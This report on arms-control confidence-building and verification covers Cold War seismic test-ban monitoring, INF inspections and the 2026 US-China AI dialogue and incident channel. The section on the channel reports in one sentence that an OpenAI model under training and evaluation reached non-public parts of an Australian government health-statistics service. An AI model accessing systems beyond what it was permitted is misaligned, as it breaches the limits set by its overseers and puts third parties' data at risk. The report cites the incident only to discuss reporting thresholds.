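If small measures gradually changed Soviet attitudes, Moscow should have become more open between Helsinki in 1975 and Gorbachev's arrival in 1985. Instead it invaded Afghanistan, used exercises to threaten Poland and went on resisting inspection. This is strong evidence against the idea that the measures built trust, but weaker evidence against the more modest claim that they gave officials definitions, forms and routines to use once their leaders wanted an agreement. The CFE negotiators finished in 20 months, from March 1989 to November 1990, after their predecessors had failed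 for more than 15 years. They had tested procedures to use, but they also had a Soviet government willing to give up far more than any before it. With only one case, nobody can say how much of the time saved was due to each.

Most plausibly, the European measures built some verification capacity in advance but very little trust. The Group of Scientific Experts did the same for the test ban. Such preparation can shorten the work after a political opening, but it cannot be relied on to produce the opening.

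### The United States and China before 2026

American and Chinese officials have much less to draw on. In January 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular meetings about safety at sea. Unlike the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, it contained no procedures to reduce harassment such as simulated attacks on each other's ships. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. The two militaries did not agree on rules for encounters between their ships, or on voluntary notice of major military activities, until 2014.

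China has also used the meetings as a bargaining tool. It cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The European talks, by contrast, continued through the worst years of the early 1980s, possibly because they had 35 participants. A superpower that walked out to punish its rival would also have offended the neutral countries that had asked for the talks, a risk that neither Washington nor Beijing faces.

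Contacts between weapons laboratories lasted an even shorter time. From the mid-1990s, scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with Chinese counterparts on guarding and accounting for nuclear material, skills that verification depends on. The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee under Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied. The relationships had taken about four years to develop and ended within months.

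Suspicion of spying is a persistent problem for confidence-building measures, and it is sometimes justified. After the Second World War, the four powers occupying Germany set up military liaison missions to improve relations with one another. Darilek records that all of them soon used the missions to gather intelligence. Similar motives exist today. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials recommended AI safety talks because they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may help to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to tell its delegates to say as little as possible.

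American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement gave neither government a way to check what the other did. Both also gave up little by agreeing, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Each therefore learns very little about the other from seeing the promise kept.

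### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

The AI talks restarted in 2026, when Donald Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to a new round on AI safety. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry described the same round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

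The leaders adopted the idea within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official announcements, which are almost identical. Both say that the countries will hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November 2026, and the Chinese State Council said it would take place in November. Two days after the announcements, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman added that China wanted the United Nations to remain the main forum for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

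Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in charge, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A week after Bessent's speech, the governments had not announced a date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary did not include the topics Bessent had listed.

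Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the security risks of AI and make sure that it always stays under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on subjects including super intelligence. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or an agreement on military AI.

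The claim that Trump and Xi reached such an agreement comes from Bessent. He told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If Beijing sees it the same way, the understanding goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

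The two governments do not appear to have held the dialogue in November. Neither seems to have announced a session by early December, although officials may have met in private, or may count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the two leaders left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

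### What the channel can and cannot do

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) proposes judging these arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so might reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Both governments have some reason to reduce that risk. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. But both also see AI as central to their rivalry, and Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins".

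Lonergan's classification seems right, and by European standards the measures are at a very early stage. Even the Helsinki rules set the size above which states should announce an exercise and how many days' notice they should give. The AI channel has no public equivalent, and EconoTimes points out that the governments have not said what counts as an incident, who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

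A closer precedent is the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which required each side to tell the other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained nuclear detonation. Officials in both countries could have recognised a detonation, but AI incidents are harder to define. In June 2026, for example, a model that OpenAI was training and evaluating got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. The company found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. It is unclear whether a similar agreement on AI would have required Washington to report the event if the service had been Chinese. A low reporting threshold would produce so many alerts that officials might stop reading them carefully, while a high one could exclude the small intrusions that look most like spying.

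The lack of verification matters less for some messages than for others. If a government admits that it has lost control of one of its own models, its rival has good reason to believe it because the admission is embarrassing. But that embarrassment may also lead the government to stay silent and hope that nobody notices. A state could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate cyberattack as an accident, much as an army might use an announced exercise to cover an attack. This would give the other side false confidence, and it would need its own evidence to discover the lie.

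The pledge on military decisions is harder still to assess from outside. Observers at a Stockholm-era exercise could count tanks, but a strike that software selected and an officer approved in two seconds looks the same to an outsider as one the officer considered for an hour. "Major" and "involved" would need definitions before anyone could say that a state had broken the pledge. The pledge also restricts how armed forces operate, and European officials in 1990 found some restrictions of that kind harder to accept than giving up tanks.

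The incident channel could improve quickly, because none of the missing pieces requires new technology. Within weeks, officials could write a list of reportable events, name duty officers and run a test call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research centre in Washington, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that. In September, the two governments went from a public proposal to an agreement in principle in only five days. More than two months later, they have not publicly settled what the channel is for, most likely because doing so has not been a priority.

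## Developing monitoring instruments that both sides accept

A limit on weapons usually requires new technology, unlike the US-China incident channel. Someone has to invent a way to measure whatever the treaty limits, and both governments then have to accept the results. Nuclear testing is the best-documented case. Seismologists worked on detecting underground explosions for almost forty years before the 1996 test-ban treaty. Comparing what they could measure with what governments would sign helps show how much of that time the science needed and how much the politics took.

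### Telling explosions from earthquakes

Underground explosions and earthquakes both send out seismic waves. The fastest, called P-waves, travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. Others spread over the surface. Seismologists can locate an event from when its P-waves reach several stations, but determining what caused it is harder.

In 1958 the only accepted method of telling an explosion from an earthquake relied on the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should move up first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so at some stations the ground should move down first. Background noise often hides this first movement. Western experts also pointed out that a government could reverse the record at its own stations by switching a few wires.

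A better method compares an event's surface waves with its P-waves, because explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equal P-waves. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, an American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with equal P-waves would have had one of about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been about 160 times larger. The average gap is smaller, a factor of about six in measurements from Nevada. Most events do not need the comparison, because about 90% of those above magnitude 4.5 are more than 30 kilometres deep or well out to sea, which rules out an underground test.

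The method works less well for small explosions, whose surface waves can disappear into the background noise. Loose, dry ground also weakens the signal, and a state can muffle a test deliberately. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times smaller. A government panel led by Lloyd Berkner thought the apparent yield was more likely to fall tenfold, which would make a 10-kiloton explosion look like 1 kiloton.

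Digging the cavity is a large job. One American project budgeted a year and $3.2 million for a cavity to hold a 100-ton explosion. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction, even though it did not have to hide the work. A 1969 study by seismologists from ten countries, summarised in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), found that stations worldwide could easily detect tests of 10 kilotons or more, but that tests below 1 kiloton, especially muffled ones, remained difficult to detect.

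### The Geneva experts and the inspection dispute

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to consider how to monitor a test ban. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test. In seven weeks they agreed to recommend a British plan for 160 to 170 stations on land, a compromise between a Soviet proposal for about 100 and an American calculation that 650 were needed. The network was supposed to identify 90% of earthquakes as large as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which Soviet experts put at 20 a year and American experts at 100.

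The governments disagreed about what the meeting was for. President Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, but the US government meant that the experts should find out whether a treaty was feasible.

The agreement began to break down within months. After eight new explosions in Nevada, only two of which gave usable data, American officials said the network would identify events reliably only down to about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that every year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated both the network's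 sensitivity and the size of the signal from a given explosion. All three errors made monitoring look harder than it was.

Latter's cavity theory damaged the talks further. Soviet delegates asked why a country that was serious about a treaty would spend money inventing ways to evade it. Their suspicion was understandable, but anyone who designs a monitoring system has to think about evasion, so research that increases verification capacity can also reduce trust.

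The Berkner panel also recommended a large research programme, which became Project Vela. Before 1960 American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The panel proposed about $18 million a year, and the government provided it. By 1970 Vela had spent about $450 million, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's seismic monitoring institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. The programme paid for a worldwide network of 125 standard stations. It also corrected the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year, a figure based on records from 1932 and 1936, to about 40.

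These results should have made the dispute over inspections easier to settle. In 1960 the United States had proposed inspecting about 30% of unidentified events, which it expected to mean 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union offered three. By August 1962 Vela's data suggested that only 10 to 15 Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 would remain unidentified each year. Inspecting 30% of those would mean three to five inspections a year, close to the Soviet offer. This comparison makes the offer look more adequate than it was, because the United States was now proposing to ban smaller tests too, and smaller events are harder to identify, but better science had still removed much of the original reason for the gap.

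Richards and Zavales report that Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections in his letters to Khrushchev, who offered two or three. Washington then reduced its demand to seven, the figure Daley cites. The two sides' figures were also seven and three in a separate dispute over how many sealed automatic seismic stations the Soviet Union would accept on its territory. Agreeing on the numbers might still not have produced a treaty, because a complete ban appeared to lack enough support in the US Senate. The July 1963 treaty, which did not cover underground tests, took ten days to negotiate and had no verification provisions.

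By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. This was partly because they could compare wave types, a method that came too late to affect the negotiations. Washington's standard covered events above magnitude 4.75, so critics of a complete ban could still object that small tests might go undetected. But apart from a short period in the late 1970s, governments did not negotiate a complete ban again until 1994.

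### The threshold treaty

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 posed a different technical problem. Seismic stations around the world can easily detect and identify a 150-kiloton explosion, but they have more difficulty telling whether its yield was 150 kilotons or 200. This difficulty had little to do with the choice of limit. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Paine worked for the NRDC, which was campaigning for a complete test ban, so the paper is not neutral, but readers can check most of its technical argument.

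Seismologists convert the magnitude of an explosion into its yield with a formula based on past explosions of known yield. The formula depends on the site. With *Y* as the yield in kilotons, Richards and Zavales give these:

- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and report a gross violation.

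American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference. But in 1977 an Air Force review panel recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. Legal tests close to the 150-kiloton limit could then look illegal, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best available correction, a few Soviet tests still appear to exceed the limit, but no more than random error would explain.

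The treaty already required each side to give the other the yields of two past explosions in each geologically distinct testing area, so that seismologists could work out the right formula for each area. But the exchange was due only when the treaty was ratified, and senators hesitated to approve it partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet yields. Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete test ban instead. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988, fourteen years after signing the treaty.

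Random error was a smaller problem than officials suggested. In the 1980s they put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. When the two sides signed the treaty, the same term had meant that only 90% would fall in that range. Combining independent methods reduces the error. If each of *n* methods has an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*n*, so two methods reduce a factor of 2 to about 1.6 and three reduce it to 1.5. A state that planned to cheat could not count on random error to hide a violation. A 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 kilotons or below, and the same chance of registering as more than 600.

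The Reagan administration preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments measure how quickly it shortens. Analysts calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3, but an error of one metre in the distance could shift the result for a 150-kiloton test by 50 kilotons. In 1988 the research office of the US Congress concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would do about as well.

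CORRTEX also needs a hole beside a bomb whose location inspectors know in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test. Some American officials saw this as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that these officials hoped the time spent on such techniques would make it easier to resist a complete ban. Gaffney also opposed a ban, so his account is stronger evidence of deliberate delay than a supporter's complaint would be.

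### Two fast experiments

The NRDC's seismologists needed only six weeks to set up their first station in Kazakhstan, on 9 July 1986, because almost everything they required already existed. Berger and colleagues built the stations to specifications that an American university consortium had published in 1984. The team's leaders had already done seismic monitoring abroad, and private foundations provided most of the American funding. In Moscow, the foreign and defence ministers and others had signed a supporting memo by 25 June. When the CPSU Central Committee accepted the memo, it also told its propaganda department to arrange television coverage. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in August 1985 and wanted to show that a ban was verifiable, so publicity was presumably one reason for the speed.

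The early results were modest. The first instruments were installed on the surface, and in November manufacturers were still making the more sensitive ones intended for boreholes about 90 metres deep. The Soviet testing pause lasted until February 1987, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to measure in their first months.

The American half of the project moved more slowly. According to the NRDC, the US government would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites around the Nevada test site only if they also watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX. The Soviet team was still due to come to the United States in November to help choose the sites without visiting them. The two halves used similar equipment and many of the same people, so this part of the delay was political.

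The two governments ran their own Joint Verification Experiment in 1988. They had agreed in December 1987 that each would explode a bomb at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield there, and they signed a detailed agreement at the Moscow summit in May. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September, nine months after the first agreement. The White House said the aim was to give Moscow the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

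The Nevada result was awkward for CORRTEX's supporters. CORRTEX cables in two holes reportedly measured yields of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the treaty limit, while Soviet seismic measurements gave 140. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that an American device had registered an American "violation". American officials replied that the true yield was below the limit. They could well have been right, because 140 kilotons is within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. But the same allowance for error applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

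After the second test, the White House nevertheless said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The verification protocol of June 1990 included measurements close to the explosion, and the US Senate approved the treaty that September. Some participants thought the personal contacts mattered more. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, as calling these contacts the main result, and another Soviet scientist as saying the two sides came to trust each other.

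These memories are good evidence about the scientists but weaker evidence about their governments. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine that Moscow had gone along with Washington on testing to avoid offending the administration while they were negotiating larger arms agreements. Moscow may therefore have accepted CORRTEX partly for reasons unrelated to how well it worked.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

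A global monitoring system needed many more governments to agree. After an expert meeting in Geneva in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would never produce one. At Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. The group was to design a network and had no mandate to negotiate a ban. More than 50 countries took part over the next twenty years, and every report, data format and procedure needed unanimous agreement, according to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*.

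The group spent little of that time in session. It had held 39 sessions by August 1994. Those whose dates Console lists lasted between four days and two weeks, so all 39 probably total about a year. Most of the work took place between sessions, in national laboratories and in three worldwide technical tests.

| | 1984 | 1991 | 1995–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data sent** | Arrival times and sizes of waves | The same, plus recordings of selected signals | Continuous recordings from the main stations |
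| **Communications** | Mostly telex | Telex, email and satellite links | Real-time data links |
| **Analysis** | Experimental data centres | Four data centres | One data centre |
| **Main weakness** | No recordings to check the readings against | The centres' results were hard to reconcile | Uneven coverage and slow recruitment of countries |

In 1984 telex carried about 80 bits a second, far too few for routine exchange of full recordings. By 1991 the group could send them, but the centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, produced lists of events that were very hard to combine. A single centre was simpler, but all governments would depend on it. North and Stead add that some countries had long objected to sharing continuous data in real time, and that rapid political change removed those objections after the second test.

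The third test came close to a working system. Over five years the Arlington centre listed 99,212 seismic events and missed only one week, in May 1995, when its database failed. Analysts still had to reject about half the events that the software proposed, and they found about a tenth of the events on the final list themselves. Getting countries to join took much longer than planned, according to NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), and some joined only with outside money or technical help. After a year, the network still needed a lot of calibration before it could locate events as precisely as planned.

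The 1996 treaty adopted the group's basic design: about 50 primary seismic stations, a larger number of auxiliary ones and a single international data centre. Negotiators added networks that detect radioactive material and sound waves in the air and sea, for a total of 337 facilities. The data centre publishes measurements, and each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. This made the system easier for governments to accept, but left them free to disagree about the same data.

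Construction of the International Monitoring System for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been slow. The first station was certified in 2000, and 303 facilities had been certified by late 2021. The treaty is not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. The network nevertheless detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so states can build much of a treaty's verification capacity before it enters into force.

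### Why warheads are harder

To confirm that a state is dismantling real warheads, inspectors need to measure radiation at close range, because a warhead in a container, unlike an underground explosion, does not send out a signal that other countries can detect from abroad. Those measurements could reveal how the weapon works, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help others build one.

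The proposed solution is an information barrier, which NORSAR (2012) describes as a device that checks a measurement against criteria set in advance and shows only a pass or a fail. For example, it might test whether a container holds more than an agreed amount of plutonium. The inspectors see a green or red light but not the underlying data.

The host must be sure that a device for inspecting warheads does not store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors must be sure that it does not show a green light regardless of what is in the container. Each side would suspect a device that the other had built alone. Once the device has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason not to let it leave, so the inspectors cannot take it home to examine. Inspectors of AI data centres may face a similar problem if they have to check a computation without seeing the model.

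One answer is the AWE design mentioned earlier, in which inspectors use some devices from a pool and examine others for tampering. Suppose the inspectors take apart three devices chosen at random from a pool of ten identical ones, then use one of the other seven. A host that alters two of the ten has a 13% chance of getting an altered device into use undetected, and a 53% chance of getting caught. Altering more or fewer gives it a lower chance of success. These odds hold only if the inspectors always recognise an altered device when they open one. Tampering inside a complex chip may be almost impossible to find, which is a strong reason to keep the electronics simple.

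American and Russian specialists worked on such barriers with the International Atomic Energy Agency from 1996 to 2002. Britain offered to work with other countries in 2005 and began joint research with Norway in 2007, according to a presentation by the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played a nuclear state and British experts played inspectors from a non-nuclear one. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt-60, according to the initiative's exercise report, so the exercises tested access procedures but did not show that a device could recognise a real warhead. By 2015 the partners were also studying how inspectors gain confidence in a verification process, according to a working paper by the initiative.

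*The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study of British research on the subject, names two later projects, the Quad partnership and the much larger International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. In the Quad, Sweden and the United States joined Britain and Norway, and the group held an exercise called LETTERPRESS in Britain in 2017. The larger partnership was planning its first demonstration with nuclear material for 2019, according to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

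These projects have been slow even though friendly countries ran them, partly because inspectors have no independent standard. Seismologists could check their formulas against explosions of known yield, but inspectors who want to test a warhead detector on a real warhead must rely on the host to supply one. The work has also had little urgency because no treaty has required states to prove that they have dismantled warheads. The INF Treaty's inspectors verified the destruction of missiles, but each side could keep the nuclear devices.

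### What counts as adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that what counts as adequate verification is a political choice. Seismologists can estimate how likely a network is to miss a 5-kiloton test, but how much of that risk a government should accept depends on how much harm a missed test would do and how much the government values the treaty. A government that wants the treaty will tolerate more uncertainty, while one that doesn't can keep asking for better verification without admitting that it opposes the treaty.

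The threshold treaty supports this argument. The Nixon and Ford administrations considered a factor-of-two uncertainty adequate, because they expected to notice repeated cheating and thought a single missed test would gain Moscow little. The Reagan administration judged seismic monitoring inadequate, although the methods had improved. Van der Vink and Paine add that the institutions that judged whether the United States could verify such treaties also opposed further limits on testing.

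Later evidence suggests that officials had underestimated seismic monitoring. After the Cold War, researchers compared recordings from Norway's large seismic station with American and Soviet test records and found that the station had registered every test, according to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo. The comparison cannot show how well the station would have detected tests that a government had tried to muffle.

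Technical doubts can be sincere even if Gallagher's argument is right. In 1958 the experts had data from only one contained explosion and a method that often failed, so even a government that wanted a complete ban could reasonably have hesitated. Better measurements also changed what governments asked for, as the American inspection figures show. Governments still have to decide whether to accept the risk that scientists find would remain with a given amount of monitoring.

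### Science, acceptance and deadlock

The table gives a rough division of the delays. The periods overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Period | Length | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| First Geneva meeting to reliable identification of larger tests | About 10 years | Science |
| Late 1960s to the start of final test-ban negotiations | About 25 years | Deadlock |
| Signing to ratification of the threshold treaty | 16 years | Deadlock, mostly in Washington |
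| Group of Scientific Experts | 20 years | Joint acceptance, communications technology and the lack of a negotiation to serve |
| Joint Verification Experiment | 9 months | Joint acceptance |
| Information barriers for warheads, since 1996 | 30 years, unfinished | Joint acceptance, unsolved technical problems and little demand |

Money shortened the scientific delay. Researchers reported the difference in surface waves in 1963, only about four years after Vela began. They still had to wait for explosions to record and for stations that could record them, and more analysis could not have replaced those recordings.

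The time needed for joint acceptance varied much more. Two governments that wanted a result completed the Joint Verification Experiment in nine months using existing methods. The Group of Scientific Experts needed unanimity among dozens of countries and had no deadline until the 1990s. With a treaty to prepare for, it would probably have finished sooner under the same rules, though perhaps not before computer networks could carry the data.

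Deadlock caused the longest delays in the testing case, but the experts kept working through it and had a tested design ready when negotiations opened. Warhead verification is harder to classify. No pair of rivals has yet had to make an information barrier work for a treaty, so nobody knows how much of the thirty years a serious effort would have saved.

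## Fielding inspectors and checking for undeclared activity

The INF Treaty's negotiators avoided the problem of recognising a real warhead by limiting missiles instead. Inspectors can identify most missiles with a tape measure, so after Reagan and Gorbachev signed, the two governments mostly had to recruit inspectors, train them and get them to the sites, which took under seven months. Looking for weapons or material that a state has not declared takes much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has needed about 14 years to reach its fullest conclusion about some countries.

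### From signature to first inspection

The United States had no inspection service when it signed the treaty, so it created the On-Site Inspection Agency. The dates in the table come from *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* by Harahan, the agency's historian.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty |
| 15 January 1988 | Reagan orders the Defense Department to set up an inspection agency |
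| 26 January | The department founds the On-Site Inspection Agency |
| 8 February | The first 40 or so staff start work |
| Mid-March | The agency has chosen 200 inspectors |
| 7 April | Mock inspections begin |
| 1 June | The treaty enters into force |
| 1 July | Real inspections begin |
| End of August | Both sides finish the baseline inspections |

Officials expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The agency's first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, had been an attaché in Moscow and run the American military liaison mission in Berlin. He had no time for a full training programme, so he interviewed every team chief himself and relied on their judgement. Most of the first 20 chiefs had at least 15 years of service and spoke Russian.

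While the agency was recruiting, Lajoie and his Soviet counterpart, General Vladimir Medvedev, settled more than a hundred practical matters in three week-long meetings. For example, they decided how aircraft would refuel and agreed that inspectors could carry a flashlight and a compass. Harder questions went to the two foreign ministers. After the ministers talked, the two sides' senior negotiators exchanged notes in mid-May to clarify nine points. The US Senate put off its final debate until it had that agreement in writing.

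The mock inspections took place at all 31 American sites covered by the treaty. American inspectors played the Soviet visitors, speaking Russian and making requests only through the escorts. Two of Lajoie's senior officers wanted to postpone the exercise because several team chiefs were unavailable, but he refused. Robert Yablonski, one of the escorts, later said it had been in the country's interest to make its mistakes before the Soviet inspectors came. Soviet inspectors also practised at their own sites.

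In a real inspection, a team of ten landed at an agreed airport and named the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to take the team there, and the team had up to 24 hours to inspect it. Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout, providing transport, answering questions and keeping them away from anything the treaty did not entitle them to see.

The inspectors checked lists in which each government had told the other how many missiles and launchers it had and where they were. Each government had also supplied photographs and diagrams of the sites. So that everyone could recognise the listed items, each side sent a special team to measure the other's equipment. The American team visited six Soviet sites, picked one missile of each type at random, and recorded its length, width, height and weight. Every later American team used those measurements.

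The Americans carried out 114 baseline inspections in 60 days, covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, according to the Federation of American Scientists' website. Soviet teams carried out 31. The two sides together counted 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives a baseline period of 90 days, probably measured from the treaty's entry into force. It also lists 133 Soviet sites, while Harahan gives 130.

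### What the agency could draw on

The agency was ready five months after its founding because it could borrow people whose training had taken much longer. The armed forces already had Russian linguists, former attachés and officers who had commanded the missiles in question. The Air Force already had planes and flew 185 teams during the baseline period. A few officers had also taken part in inspections under the Stockholm agreement.

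This was a large part of why the Defense Department got the job. A task force that began work a week before the signing compared the department, which had 3.3 million employees, with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had 188. The task force thought the department could set up an inspection agency within 90 days. But the new agency was badly short of support staff, and its employees commonly worked 60 to 70 hours a week. A treaty that required inspectors to count AI chips would need a similar pool of specialists, or time to train one.

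The two governments also saved time by starting inspections before they had agreed on all the detailed rules. They did not finish those rules until December 1989, about 18 months after the treaty entered into force. Waiting for them would have delayed the first inspectors until 1990. A joint commission met 26 times over 13 years to settle disputes and procedures, and the State Department counts 16 amendments to the rules.

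### The factory gates and the X-ray dispute

The treaty also allowed each side to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one factory in the other's country, day and night, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. They could check any departing vehicle big enough to carry such a motor.

The Americans went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow, and had a harder task. The plant there had assembled SS-20 missiles, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling SS-25s, which it allowed. The two types had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. One difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in an SS-20 and 3.07 metres in an SS-25. The Americans planned to X-ray the railcars with a system called CargoScan to detect that 20-centimetre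 difference through a closed canister.

According to Harahan, CargoScan was still not running a year after the inspectors reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. A working machine therefore cannot have made the treaty possible, though some accounts say that CargoScan did. Technicians installed the X-ray unit in January 1990. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the operating procedures, the radiation safety rules and the arrangements for storing the tapes. On 1 March a missile left the plant, and the Americans asked to scan it. The Soviet side refused, and the railcar sat under American guard for eight days while the two governments argued.

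On 9 March Soviet officials removed the railcar unscanned, then two more the same day. US Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from Washington and Moscow then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that satisfied the Soviet side without weakening the system. CargoScan was working by the end of March, almost 21 months after the inspectors arrived and 27 months after the signing.

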